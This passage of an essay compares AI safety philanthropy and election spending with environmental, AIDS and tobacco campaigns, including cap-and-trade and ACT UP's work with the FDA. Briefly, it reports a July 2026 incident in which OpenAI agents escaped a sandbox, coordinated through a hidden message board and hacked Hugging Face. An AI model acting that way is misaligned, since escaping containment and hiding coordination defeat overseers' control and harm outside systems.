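One of the people Chen consulted suggested that a crash might not matter much, because money for AI safety would be less useful in that world. If share prices fell because AI had stopped improving, the danger would presumably fall too, and the field could shrink without much harm. But the field could also lose its income while the danger stayed just as great. Cheap competitors could wipe out the leading companies' profits while AI kept improving, or, in Chen's example, the American government could shut down Anthropic in favour of a rival.

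### Evaluators and their donors

The Next Web raises a more specific objection, about the organisations that check whether AI systems are safe. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI escaped from a sandbox, a closed testing environment, and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI asked two outside organisations to help it find out what had happened: Redwood Research and METR, which tests the abilities of advanced models. Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, and two METR researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

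Redwood depends on donations, including the $36.6 million from Coefficient. That money came from a fund built mainly on Facebook shares, so OpenAI had no control over it. But if most of Coefficient's future donors own shares in Anthropic and OpenAI, evaluators' budgets will rise and fall with the value of the companies they examine. A damning report could then, at least in principle, make an evaluator's own donors poorer.

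Berger has answered part of this charge. He told Smith that Redwood's kind of work "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support," because governments move slowly and their own AI institutes have had trouble keeping staff. He doesn't want companies to regulate themselves, and he thinks philanthropy should pay for the expertise until governments are ready to regulate and can hire the people it has trained. He also denied being too close to one company, saying, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation."

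This is a good argument for paying evaluators with charitable money, but a weaker one for relying on donors who own shares in the companies being evaluated. Coefficient could answer the objection more directly by reserving money from other sources for evaluators.

There is little sign so far that funding has softened anyone's conclusions. The investigators published an account of the July incident that must have been unwelcome to OpenAI, whose agents coordinated through a hidden message board before reaching outside systems. But OpenAI is the easier company to criticise. Coefficient is a favourite of Anthropic's executives, so an evaluator worried about its next grant would have more reason to go easy on Anthropic. A fair test would compare how the same evaluator treats similar failures at the two companies.

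The need for access may put more pressure on investigators than the need for money. Redwood and METR could investigate only because OpenAI let them in, and a company that disliked their report could invite someone else next time. Access to OpenAI's records is also harder to replace than a grant, which could come from another donor, because only OpenAI can provide it.

### Political money

The pro-industry network Leading the Future, which began in August 2025, is a clear case of counter-mobilisation. It works through super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. The network wants light regulation and a single national law that would override state AI laws. According to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, on top of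 the money from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

Its founders were following the example of the cryptocurrency industry, which spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the method as collecting a huge fund, punishing a few candidates who want regulation, and rewarding allies in both parties. Most of the effect comes from fear, since a candidate who has watched a colleague lose may keep quiet even if no one spends money against her.

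This time the threat also mobilised the other side. Public First, a rival network that wants stronger safeguards, appeared within months. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency investment fund, told Curi that he started giving after seeing Leading the Future's early fundraising, because he didn't want AI to go the way of crypto. Guardrails Alliance, a group backed by technology workers, raised $11.7 million. OpenAI's top-donating employees gave hundreds of thousands of dollars to a candidate their president's network was trying to defeat and to groups supporting him (Pho and Waldron, 2026, *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's*).

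That candidate was Alex Bores, co-author of a New York law on AI safety, who was running in a Democratic primary for Congress in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent nearly twice that, about $15 million, supporting him. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies, as Hashim and Irwin note. Leading the Future had opposed Bores, but the winner's position on AI was much the same.

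After that, the industry's network became cautious. It spent about $10 million on the general election in November, mostly on uncompetitive races. The most it spent on a close race was $4.8 million, to support Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Her opponent called her "Data Center Darline," and she lost. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that on the same day, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures and Democrats won control of Congress.

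By mid-October, Leading the Future had spent $28.4 million, compared with the safety side's $48 million. Most Republicans in close races lost whichever network supported them, and a national swing towards the Democrats explains those losses better than either side's advertising does. The safety side's higher spending may therefore not be why it won. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

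The crypto industry's method probably failed here because voters cared about AI. Few people choose a candidate for her views on cryptocurrency, so in 2024 a politician could give the industry what it wanted with little risk of losing votes. By 2026, an opponent could attack a candidate for taking AI money.

The industry's spending may still gain it influence later. Leading the Future has supported more than 40 candidates from both parties and had just over $20 million left after the election. Money spent on safe seats can make a future legislator more willing to talk to the industry, even though it doesn't change who wins. Leading the Future supported Nathaniel Moran, a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act, so it may care more about good relations with winners than about their current views. Election results also don't show how many candidates decided to say nothing about AI.

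Public First also has an industry patron. In July, Anthropic (2026) announced another $20 million donation to Public First Action, a non-profit associated with the network, bringing its donations to $40 million. That is more than 65 times what PauseAI had raised in three years. Public First Action may spend the money on public education and policy work, but not on influencing any election. The money can still help campaigns indirectly, because an organisation that no longer has to raise money for its educational work can ask other donors to fund campaigns.

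Anthropic wants governments to verify companies' safety claims, fine companies that break the rules, and be able to block dangerous models. These policies go well beyond disclosure but stop short of a pause. Public First may well have wanted the same policies without Anthropic's money, since it was founded to oppose Leading the Future. But Anthropic's gifts make this version of AI safety much more prominent in Washington than PauseAI's.

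Some outsiders see the two networks as one lobby. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million given by AI companies, executives and investors to political groups tied to the industry, and lists Anthropic alongside OpenAI and Andreessen. It objects to a few rich companies choosing their own regulators, an objection that would apply even if Anthropic were right about every policy.

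Safety donors also disagree about whether to take sides between the parties. Guardrails Alliance has opposed some Democrats, and other Democrats complained that this could help elect Republicans who are less keen on regulation. Allies of President Trump have attacked Anthropic and the safety advocates around it. Advocates need 60 votes in the Senate, so they have reason to worry about AI safety becoming one party's cause.

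The LessWrong writer garrison (2026), in *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong*, thinks the worry about polarization is exaggerated when a policy is popular. He notes that Trump gave way on tariffs under fierce partisan criticism because the tariffs were unpopular and the criticism was hurting him. Garrison would fund groups on both the left and the right. His argument fits the 2026 elections reasonably well, but it rests on a few chosen examples and holds only while regulating AI stays popular with both parties' voters. Support from both parties can fade, as it did for climate campaigners in the United States.

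## Environmental groups after they gained access to government and business

For about two decades after 1970, American environmental groups had allies in both parties. They used this access to defend the country's main pollution laws and became some of the most skilled lobbyists in Washington. In 2009 and 2010, the largest of them tried and failed to win a national limit on carbon emissions by bargaining with big companies. Critics blamed the failure on habits the groups had picked up during their years of access.

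### From Earth Day to professional lobbying

About 20 million Americans took part in the first Earth Day in April 1970. Congress passed the Clean Air Act that year, the Clean Water Act in 1972 and the Endangered Species Act in 1973. President Nixon, a Republican, set up the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA).

The new laws changed which work was most useful. The EPA had to turn general aims into limits on particular pollutants, and companies fought those limits in court. The political scientist Theda Skocpol describes in *Naming the Problem* (2013) how the big environmental groups expanded their staffs to write scientific reports, file lawsuits and lobby congressional aides. The sociologists Robert Mitchell, Angela Mertig and Riley Dunlap counted about 820,000 members in the main national lobbying groups in 1969 and more than three million in 1990. By then the groups' combined budgets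 exceeded $200 million a year.

Many of the new members joined by post and never attended a meeting. Sending a cheque is much easier than spending an evening organising, which helps explain how membership could almost quadruple without a similar rise in activity.

Lobbying, litigation and economic analysis can narrow a group's agenda without anyone deciding to narrow it. A lobbyist who asks a senator's aides what could pass will hear only the options they consider realistic, and she also needs to stay on good terms with them. Lawyers look for harms a court can remedy, and economists for those a price can reduce. Members who only send money can stop giving, but they have no meeting where they can object to the narrower agenda.

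But professional staff also protected what the movement had won. They could follow the drafting of dozens of regulations, which volunteers would have struggled to do. When the Reagan administration tried to weaken environmental rules in the 1980s, the groups fought back in Congress and used the threat to recruit hundreds of thousands of people by mail.

Activists in poor and non-white neighbourhoods complained that the large groups ignored them. In 1982 police arrested more than 500 people who were protesting against a toxic waste landfill in Warren County, North Carolina, where most residents were black. In 1990 the SouthWest Organizing Project, based in New Mexico, and about a hundred other activists wrote to ten of the largest environmental groups, accusing them of making decisions about communities of colour without consulting those communities, and of hiring few people from them. The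 activists' campaigns became known as the environmental justice movement.

The complaint was fair, but it is weak evidence that access had narrowed the groups' agenda. The Sierra Club began in 1892 as a club for people who loved California's mountains, and several other large groups also started with wilderness or wildlife. These groups had neglected city neighbourhoods long before they had lobbyists. Access probably gave them little reason to change, since the officials they dealt with were not asking about those neighbourhoods either.

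### How the carbon cap became the main demand

In 1986 Fred Krupp, the head of the Environmental Defense Fund, called for environmentalists to work with business instead of opposing it by reflex. He then helped President George H. W. Bush design a trading system for the pollution that causes acid rain. Congress adopted it in 1990, and emissions fell further than expected, at a lower cost. This success in working with government and business persuaded many professional environmentalists to try the same method on carbon dioxide.

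Under a cap-and-trade system, the government decides how much pollution to allow, say 100 tonnes, and issues 100 allowances of one tonne each. A company that can cut its emissions cheaply does so and sells its spare allowances to a company that can't. The government then lowers the total each year. If it auctions the allowances, it raises money that it can spend or return to the public. If it gives them away, the companies keep that value. Companies may also be allowed to buy offsets, which means paying for emissions cuts elsewhere, for example by paying a forest's owner not to fell it. Offsets weaken the cap if the owner would have left the forest standing anyway.

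In January 2007 the Environmental Defense Fund, the Natural Resources Defense Council and several other groups launched the US Climate Action Partnership (USCAP) with the heads of more than two dozen large companies. Each member paid $100,000 a year and sent its chief executive to the negotiations. The members planned to agree on a detailed bill in private and then lobby Congress to pass it, with the companies helping to win Republican votes.

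Skocpol argues that companies had a stronger bargaining position than environmental groups. A company could negotiate favourable terms inside USCAP while its trade association lobbied against the resulting bill. The environmental groups had no similar option, because criticising the deal in public would have destroyed it. They repeatedly made concessions on free allowances and offsets. The bill that reached the House would initially have given away about 85% of the allowances.

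Some of this was ordinary compromise. Krupp had preferred market methods for twenty years, so the companies didn't talk him into them, and many of the bill's supporters saw it as a start that later laws could strengthen. A more serious concession came in 2010, when Senate negotiators whom USCAP supported were willing to remove the EPA's power to regulate greenhouse gases under the Clean Air Act. The movement would have given up a tool it already had, and Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth and the Sierra Club were furious.

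### Passage in the House, failure in the Senate

The House passed the bill in June 2009 by 219 votes to 212, with 44 Democrats voting against it and eight Republicans voting for it. If those eight had voted no, the bill would have lost by 220 to 211, so seeking votes from both parties was reasonable.

The Senate was harder, because opponents could block any bill that had fewer than 60 supporters. Senators had voted on three earlier versions.

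| Year | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 43 | 55 |
| 2005 | 38 | 60 |
| 2008 | 48 | 36 |

Supporters said six absent senators would have backed the 2008 bill, bringing it to 54 votes. They expected to gain the remaining votes they needed in that November's elections. Instead, Republicans who had once been sympathetic withdrew, including John McCain, who had sponsored the first two bills. An explosion on a BP oil rig in April 2010 then made it harder to offer new drilling to senators from oil states in return for their votes. In July the Democratic leader, Harry Reid, gave up without holding a vote.

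### Skocpol's diagnosis

Skocpol thinks the campaign failed largely because its insiders had no organised support across the country. She compares it with the campaign for President Obama's health insurance law, which the same Congress passed in March 2010, during the same recession.

Health reformers had paid for a network called Health Care for America Now, which linked unions, consumer groups and community organisations in dozens of states. It cost $47 million over about two years, and one foundation, Atlantic Philanthropies, gave $27 million of that. Its members agreed on a specific demand, a public insurance plan that would compete with private ones. In the final weeks they dropped the demand but kept pressing Democrats in their home districts to pass the bill.

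Climate campaigners spent more, but mostly on persuasion. Al Gore's Alliance for Climate Protection had $80 million to $100 million a year. Clean Energy Works, which began only after the House vote, reportedly sent about 200 organisers to 28 states and spent about $50 million on advertising. The advertisements promised green jobs and energy independence without explaining the bill. Skocpol wrote that the campaign treated the public as "a kind of background chorus." In a May 2009 poll, only 24% of Americans said they understood what "cap and trade" meant. Opponents called it "cap and tax" and said it would cost each family up to $3,100 a year.

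The Rockefeller Family Fund commissioned her report, according to Scholars Strategy Network's *The Politics of America's Fight against Global Warming*. The fund's director, Lee Wasserman, had already published his own criticism of the campaign, so he probably welcomed her conclusions. Her argument must still hold up against several other explanations.

The recession is a weak explanation for the carbon cap's failure. It pushed the environment down voters' priorities, but it did the same to health care, and the health bill passed. Many campaigners also blamed Obama for putting health care first, but the White House helped find the last House votes for the carbon cap months before it did the same for health care. When campaigners asked for more help in the Senate, Obama's chief of staff told them "to get me some Republicans."

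The Senate's rules and the growing division between the parties are harder to dismiss, and Skocpol gives both a large role. Conservative media had been casting doubt on climate science since at least 2006, and Republican voters had become much more sceptical by the time Obama took office. In 2009 and 2010 the Tea Party, a conservative protest movement with about 900 local groups, helped defeat moderate Republicans in primaries, including Mike Castle of Delaware, who had supported cap and trade.

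These facts make the comparison with health care less convincing. The health bill needed no Republican votes, because all 60 members of the Senate Democratic caucus voted for it in December 2009. After losing a seat in January, Democrats completed the legislation through reconciliation, a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority. The health network therefore had to keep Democrats loyal. A similar climate network would have had to win over Republicans who feared losing their next primary, and a left-leaning coalition could hardly have eased that fear.

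It might have helped with Democrats, though. In April 2009 the Senate voted against using reconciliation for a carbon cap, and more than twenty Democrats joined the majority. Most of them represented states with coal, oil or heavy industry and heard little organised support for the bill there. If a network had changed those votes, campaigners would have needed 50 senators instead of 60. Skocpol is therefore more persuasive about what the movement needed over the next ten years than about whether a better campaign could have won in 2010.

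### How foundations set the menu

*Strategic philanthropy in the post-Cap-and-Trade years* (Nisbet, 2018) traces much of the large groups' strategy to a few foundations. In 1991 three of them set up the Energy Foundation to pool their grants, mainly for renewable energy and energy efficiency. In 2007 a group of funders published *Design to Win*, a plan for climate philanthropy with carbon pricing as a central element. The following year they created another pooled fund, ClimateWorks. The two funds took in $2.2 billion over the next decade and spent much of it outside the United States, according to *The failure of climate philanthropy* (Gunther, 2018).

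Pooling money among funders saved grantees from applying to many of them, but it also left grantees with fewer other funders to turn to if they disagreed. Critics alleged that when groups questioned the Energy Foundation's goals, it warned them that they might lose their funding. Between 2008 and 2011 the *Design to Win* funders gave out more than $368 million, and 25 organisations received over half of it. Very little of the money went to grassroots organising.

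Nisbet then examined 2,502 American grants that 19 foundations made between 2011 and 2015, worth $556.7 million in all.

| Purpose | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Communication, media and mobilisation | $151.5 million | 27% |
| Renewable energy and efficiency | $140.3 million | 25% |
| Limiting fossil fuels | $69.4 million | 12% |
| Cleaner gas, carbon capture and similar technologies | $10.5 million | 2% |
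| Promoting a carbon tax or carbon trading | $0.7 million | 0.1% |
| Promoting nuclear power | None | 0% |

Carbon pricing almost vanished from these foundations' grants within a few years of being their main goal, so funders can evidently change priorities quickly when a policy fails. Their omission of nuclear power is harder to explain, because it produces little carbon and many experts expected to need it. Nisbet thinks the foundations left it out because of their shared outlook. But many environmentalists had campaigned against nuclear power since the 1970s, long before the Energy Foundation existed, so the groups may have already agreed with their donors rather than been influenced by them. Inside Philanthropy's *Skewed Priorities?* adds that the foundation behind Nisbet's study had also given millions to the Breakthrough Institute, which promotes nuclear power.

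An earlier study of the Energy Foundation and other funders, by Delfin and Tang in 2007, found a more varied pattern, with money going to local activists as well as to moderate national organisations. The largest recipient in Nisbet's data, the Sierra Club, received $48.9 million, most of it for a campaign with local groups to close coal-fired power stations. Cheap natural gas also helped close them, but the campaign fought coal companies directly rather than lobbying timidly, and the foundations of Michael Bloomberg and the MacArthur family paid for it.

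The sociologist Tim Bartley found in 2007 that foundations had also used protest in forestry. In the 1980s activists called for boycotts of tropical timber. Several foundations preferred certification, which lets forest owners sell wood under a label after inspectors check how the forest is managed. They coordinated their grants to build the certification system, including the Forest Stewardship Council, which set the standards from 1993. They also funded groups that protested against shops selling uncertified wood. After one such campaign, the American chain Home Depot promised in 1999 to favour certified products.

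Bartley's case differs from simple channelling because the donors did not cut off the radicals' funding. Protesters frightened the retailers, and certification gave the retailers something to agree to. The activists got a result that a boycott alone could not have achieved, but the donors had decided what kind of result it would be. Companies could now point to a voluntary alternative when groups wanted governments to restrict the timber trade.

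### How much money reaches grassroots groups

Climate philanthropy has grown substantially since the carbon cap failed. ClimateWorks' *Funding trends 2026* (2026) estimates that foundations and individuals gave between $11.7 billion and $18.4 billion in 2024 to limit climate change, about 2.1% of all charitable giving worldwide. *Giving to climate change mitigation has doubled since 2020* (Menon and Dooley, 2026) puts one part of this, apparently the money from foundations, at $6 billion, up 30% in a year. Foundations gave $1.7 billion in 2019, according to ClimateWorks' *Funding trends 2024* (2024).

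Some donors took the criticism of 2010 seriously. Inside Philanthropy's *With Federal Climate Action Back on the Table, How Will Funders Respond?* (2020) reports that the main backers of cap and trade had put more into organising since 2009. About $43 million of the grants Nisbet studied went directly to mobilising the public. Two large recipients, the Nature Conservancy and a joint project of the major environmental groups, got some $26 million of that. The remaining $17 million was about 3% of all the grants.

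Other estimates are similar, although they define grassroots work differently. The National Committee for Responsive Philanthropy (NCRP) campaigns for community groups to get more money. Its *Overview of The Just Returns Project Series* examined 50 influential American funders and found that less than 3% of the money in its sample reached such groups between 2016 and 2021. NCRP's *Growing Resources for Climate Justice Grassroots* gives a figure of 3.75% for work oriented towards justice and equity, citing Candid, an organisation that collects data on grants. NCRP also cites figures from an association of environmental funders showing that half the money went to 3% of grantees in 2021.

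Three per cent of $6 billion is still $180 million, about a third of what the eleven main AI safety funders gave to the whole field in 2025.

Some climate donors, like some AI safety donors, hold shares in the industry they oppose. Climate Justice Alliance's *The Just Returns Project* (2024) found that 28% of the 50 foundations it examined had invested a total of $550 million in private equity firms that own fossil fuel companies. But the 50 foundations held $146 billion in total. Even allowing for investments the researchers could not trace, these foundations could probably lose all their oil and coal investments and keep making grants. It is less certain that donors whose fortunes come from AI could keep making grants if they lost their AI investments.

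### New protest groups and the climate law of 2022

After 2010 some environmentalists stopped waiting for Congress. The group 350.org brought tens of thousands of people to rallies against the Keystone XL pipeline, which would have carried oil from Canada, and urged universities to sell their shares in fossil fuel companies. Foundations gave fairly little money specifically for these campaigns. In Nisbet's data, grants to oppose pipelines totaled $155,000 over five years and grants for divestment about $1.3 million, though broader grants may have paid for some of the same work. But the Rockefeller Brothers Fund was 350.org's main supporter among the foundations he studied, and the Wallace Global Fund helped coordinate the divestment movement. President Obama rejected Keystone XL in 2015, President Trump revived it, and President Biden cancelled it in 2021.

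Newer groups used more confrontational tactics. In November 2018 the Sunrise Movement, a group founded the year before by young Americans, occupied the office of Nancy Pelosi, who was about to become Speaker of the House, to demand a Green New Deal, a huge programme of public spending on clean energy and jobs. The same month, Extinction Rebellion blocked bridges in London. One of its founders later helped start Just Stop Oil. By 2020 every leading Democratic candidate for president had a large climate plan, and Biden put Sunrise's director on a panel that helped write his.

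Congress passed the Inflation Reduction Act in August 2022. It offered about $370 billion for clean energy, mostly as tax credits for people and companies that built wind and solar farms, made batteries or bought electric cars. Democrats passed it through reconciliation without any Republican votes, and Vice President Harris broke a tie in the Senate.

Outside pressure and inside work both contributed to the law. Protesters helped make climate a priority for a party that had avoided the subject in 2012. As the Green New Deal's supporters had wanted, the law paid for clean energy instead of making dirty energy more expensive. But the Breakthrough Institute and others had argued for years for public investment in clean technology. Tax credits for wind power dated from 1992, and lobbyists had repeatedly persuaded Congress to renew them.

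Joe Manchin, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, held the decisive vote. He had fired a rifle at a copy of the cap-and-trade bill in a 2010 campaign advertisement. Activists in kayaks surrounded his houseboat in 2021 without visible effect. He agreed to the law only after private talks with the Senate's Democratic leader, and it required the government to keep offering land and sea for oil and gas drilling. Protest seems to have been the main force putting a large climate bill on the agenda, but its passage depended mostly on negotiators. This fits the general finding that protest has the most influence early in the lawmaking process.

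### Which gains lasted

Supporters expected the tax credits to be hard to repeal because much of the new investment went to districts that elected Republicans. In August 2024, eighteen House Republicans asked their leaders not to repeal all the credits. But in July 2025 Congress cut them back sharply, and nearly all of those eighteen who were still in office voted for the cuts. The new law ended the credits for electric cars that September and gave wind and solar developers a short deadline to start building. It kept the credits for nuclear power, geothermal energy and batteries, with tighter restrictions.

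Republicans also used reconciliation, with Vice President Vance breaking a tie in the Senate. A law that one party passes with 50 senators and a vice president can be repealed the same way. If the carbon cap had passed in 2010, opponents would normally have needed 60 votes to remove it, the same requirement that defeated the insiders. Seeking Republican support was therefore a sensible way to make a law last, even though it failed to produce one.

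The laws of the early 1970s, which followed mass participation and had support in both parties, have lasted best. The Clean Air Act has been in force for more than half a century, through several hostile administrations, and professional groups have defended it in court. But presidents can still get the EPA to apply it less strictly. In 2025 the Trump administration proposed revoking the scientific finding behind the agency's rules on greenhouse gases. It also cancelled the executive order on environmental justice that President Clinton had signed in 1994, four years after activists sent their letter to the large groups. An executive order needs only a president's signature to create or cancel.

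## What happened when health authorities took up AIDS and tobacco campaigns

The big environmental groups bargained with business and government for a carbon cap but didn't get one. American campaigners on AIDS and smoking became more involved in the institutions they wanted to change. AIDS activists voted on the committees that planned drug trials, and public money funded some of the coalitions fighting the tobacco companies. Both campaigns became part of official health policy and helped save a great many lives.

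### Four stages of co-optation

*A Stage Model of Social Movement Co-optation* (Coy and Hedeen, 2005) describes how institutions absorb a movement, based on a study of community mediation. The mediation movement began in the United States in the late 1970s as an alternative to the courts, which its founders thought slow, expensive and out of touch. Volunteers helped people settle their own disputes, and advocates hoped this would give neighbourhoods more control over local conflicts. Over the next 25 years, mediation programmes became more and more entangled with the courts.

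Burchell and Cook summarise the model's four stages in *CSR, Co-optation and Resistance*. The last column of the table lists signs an observer might look for.

| Stage | What happens | Likely signs |
|---|---|---|
| Inception | People organise a challenge and the institution begins to respond | Protests, first meetings, small concessions |
| Appropriation | The institution takes over the movement's language and methods, and invites its members to take part | Officials use activists' terms, perhaps with a new meaning; activists join advisory panels |
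| Assimilation | The institution absorbs the movement's people and goals | Activists hold official posts; fewer people are left to organise protests |
| Regulation | The institution turns the new activity into a routine with written rules | Standards, licences and conditions on grants |

A court that offers "mediation" to clear its backlog has adopted the movement's word and method but dropped the idea of neighbourhood control. If the state then requires mediators to hold a qualification, it may shut out the volunteers who started the movement.

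Coy and Hedeen did not think every movement goes through the stages in order or ends up fully co-opted. Burchell and Cook object that other scholars treat co-optation as almost inevitable once campaigners start talking to an institution, and overlook that campaigners can notice the danger and resist. Guevara Fino (2025), in *The inner struggle*, notes a different objection, that people who use the word "co-optation" judge activists morally in terms that have little to do with the activists' own experience.

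The signs in the table also look much the same whether a movement is winning or losing, because an official rule may neutralise the activists' demand or grant it in full.

### ACT UP and the drug regulators

In the spring of 1987, people with AIDS in the United States had one approved drug against the virus, AZT. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally required three rounds of human trials before approving a new drug, a process that typically took six to eight years. Most people with AIDS could not expect to live that long.

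The playwright Larry Kramer and others founded the AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power, or ACT UP, in New York that year. Epstein's *Impure Science* (1996) reports that by the end of 1988 the New York group had a budget of $300,000 and more than 150 people at its weekly meetings. In a survey of 413 members, 80% were men, 78% were white and 35% had done some postgraduate study.

The FDA's first concessions were small. In March 1987 it announced a scheme for giving unapproved drugs to dying patients at their doctors' request, which Epstein considers little more than a written version of the agency's existing practice. In July 1988 it said patients could import small amounts of unapproved drugs for their own use. ACT UP kept protesting, and on 11 October more than a thousand people demonstrated outside the agency's headquarters in Maryland, some lying on the ground under mock tombstones. Police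 arrested about 200 of them.

Two weeks later a much smaller group met FDA officials. David Barr, a lawyer in ACT UP, recalled that they raised only about five of their forty demands, which they had chosen beforehand and made sure they understood.

Few of these activists had any scientific training. Mark Harrington, who had worked as a waiter and freelance writer, stayed up one night listing the words he needed to understand, and the list grew into a fifty-page glossary for other members. Iris Long was an exception. She had been a pharmaceutical chemist for twenty years, and she taught the new recruits. Brenda Lein, who had a Mohawk and seven earrings in one ear when she went to meetings in San Francisco, found that researchers took her seriously, if reluctantly, once she could discuss their work. Epstein attributes this to scientists' own standards, which required them to judge an argument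 on its merits, whoever made it.

Activists and their doctors also produced their own evidence. In May 1987 a group of them asked Anthony Fauci, who ran the government's AIDS research programme at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), to recommend inhaled pentamidine to prevent a pneumonia that killed many people with AIDS. Fauci refused because there were no data showing that it worked. Community clinics in New York and San Francisco then ran their own trials, and in 1989 the treatment became the first drug the FDA had approved solely on the results of community-based research.

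### How the activists changed the trials

The hardest argument concerned people too ill to wait for a trial to finish. Ellen Cooper, who headed the FDA's antiviral drugs division, thought that if patients could easily get untested drugs, nobody would need to join a trial, so trials would slow down or stop and future patients would suffer for the sake of current ones.

Martin Delaney, who ran the San Francisco group Project Inform, replied that the restrictions were already ruining the trials. Desperate patients lied or paid bribes to get in. Some secretly took other drugs, and others mixed their pills with those of fellow participants so that everyone got some of the real drug. This made the results unreliable, which gave even researchers unmoved by appeals to patients' rights good reason to worry. Delaney argued that if patients had another way to get the drug, those who still volunteered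 would be more likely to follow the rules.

Kramer had called Fauci "an incompetent idiot," but in June 1989 Fauci changed his mind and backed a "parallel track," an idea developed by Jim Eigo and other ACT UP members. Once a drug had passed its first safety trials, patients who couldn't or wouldn't join the later trials could get it free while those trials continued. Fauci said it was unnecessary "to hold a gun to their heads" to make people take part.

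ACT UP kept protesting after this success, and in May 1990 about a thousand people demonstrated at the NIH. Activists later became full voting members of committees responsible for the trials, a change that Epstein's *The Construction of Lay Expertise* (1995) treats as a sign of how credible they had become. In 1992 the FDA adopted "accelerated approval" rules, which let it approve a drug on early evidence, such as a rise in patients' immune cells, if the manufacturer ran further trials afterwards.

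All four of Coy and Hedeen's stages appear here, but two of them helped the activists. Fauci took over the parallel track, a proposal that the activists had written and wanted him to adopt. The 1992 rules then turned the demand for faster access into a routine, which the model calls regulation. The absorbing institution also changed, as Selznick had found in the Tennessee Valley.

The activists also had allies with different aims, including the *Wall Street Journal* and the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Both had long argued that the FDA was holding back the drug companies, and some of these allies wanted to repeal the 1962 law that made companies prove their drugs worked. Barr said ACT UP worried about helping them, but not enough to stop. Consumer groups and many liberals took the other side.

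### The cost to the wider movement

Harrington said that as early as 1989, after ACT UP testified to a federal committee on cancer and AIDS drugs, the activists had become "sort of inside/outside, and not just outside." He felt some regret, because they now shared responsibility for what happened.

Epstein found that activists who learned the language of medicine also picked up some of its habits. Project Inform told its readers to judge a study by its authors' reputations and the journal's prestige, much as a doctor would. In 1988, activists from the same movement had poured fake blood outside Harvard Medical School to protest against "what Harvard calls 'good science.'" The activists who had become specialists could now argue with researchers in terms that many other members couldn't follow, so those members found it harder to question what the specialists agreed to.

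ACT UP's members disagreed about how worthwhile it was to meet with government officials. In 1991 some women in the New York group proposed stopping the meetings for six months, which was a very long time for members who were ill and waiting for a drug.

In January 1992 about a dozen members of ACT UP New York's Treatment and Data Committee left to form the Treatment Action Group (TAG). TAG's own history says infighting had distracted them from research at a time when many of ACT UP's leaders and members were ill or dying. A left-wing critique, *ACT-UP and the AIDS Crisis*, describes wealthy and influential members setting up an invitation-only group. Both accounts are partisan, but they are compatible. TAG could concentrate on research because it no longer had to persuade members with other priorities.

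The founders of Treatment Action Group (TAG) kept protesting after they left. Five days after the split, according to TAG, eight of them chained themselves to trucks outside a Massachusetts drug company over the price of a treatment for an eye infection. Their views on drug approval changed more than their tactics. The magazine POZ describes a furious quarrel with other AIDS groups after the financial weekly *Barron's* quoted a TAG member, Spencer Cox, as wanting the FDA to slow down. TAG's critics thought patients had a right to any reasonably safe drug, while TAG had come to think patients also had a right to know whether an expensive drug worked.

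TAG may have absorbed the scientists' priorities along with their vocabulary, but it also had new evidence. In 1993, a large European trial found that infected people who started AZT before they had symptoms lived no longer than those who waited. Many people had taken a toxic drug early for no lasting benefit. Even so, TAG, unlike ACT UP, had no large membership that could vote against its new position.

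About 50,000 Americans with AIDS died in 1995. Within two years, annual deaths had fallen by more than half, mainly because doctors had begun combining older drugs with a new class called protease inhibitors. Scientists in companies and public laboratories discovered these drugs, and activists helped get them tested and approved sooner. In 1996 the FDA reviewed one of them, indinavir, in 42 days. Nobody knows how many more people would have died if the review had taken a year.

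ACT UP shrank during the same decade, but access to officials was probably not the main cause. The movement kept growing for some time after the FDA and NIH began to listen. Socialist Alternative, a partisan source, says ACT UP had more than 100 chapters by 1990 and over 800 people at its New York meetings. The decline began before protease inhibitors arrived, so the first members to leave did not leave because the danger had passed. Deaths, exhaustion and quarrels, some of them about access, are better explanations.

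Members who stayed away from the trial committees also won a major change. After a long campaign by women in the movement, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) widened its definition of AIDS in January 1993 to include invasive cervical cancer and several other conditions.

### Tobacco campaigners inside government

Tobacco control is harder to fit into the stage model because many of its campaigners worked in health institutions from the start. The surgeon general, the government's chief spokesman on public health, announced in 1964 that smoking caused lung cancer. In a 2022 case study of the campaign from 1964 to 2000, the animal protection group Mercy For Animals observes that advocates become less central as institutions make more of the changes.

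Mark Wolfson (2001) studied the anti-smoking campaign in Minnesota, which restricted smoking in most public places as early as 1975. He found that officials and movement leaders worked so closely that it was hard to tell the state from the movement. Doctors, hospitals and charities such as the American Lung Association gave the campaign premises, contacts and respectability that volunteers would have needed years to acquire.

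This closeness also had disadvantages, because public employees can't lobby as freely as private citizens. In the 1990s the National Cancer Institute paid for anti-smoking coalitions in 17 states, including Minnesota. The tobacco industry and its allies accused the coalitions of using public money for illegal lobbying. Coalition staff then had to spend time defending themselves and became warier of pressing for new laws.

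### The settlement that divided the campaigners

By 1997 the tobacco companies faced lawsuits from dozens of state attorneys general, who wanted them to repay the cost of treating sick smokers. In June the two sides announced a national deal, which needed Congress's approval. The companies would pay $368.5 billion over 25 years, accept limits on advertising and let the FDA regulate nicotine, with some restrictions. In return, Congress would protect them from class-action lawsuits and from punitive damages for past misconduct.

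The deal split the movement. Matthew Myers of the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids had joined the negotiations and thought advocates should influence a deal that might happen without them. Others were angry that anyone had bargained for them in private. The American Lung Association and Americans for Nonsmokers' Rights opposed legal protection for the companies. So did C. Everett Koop, a former surgeon general, and David Kessler, who had just left his post as head of the FDA.

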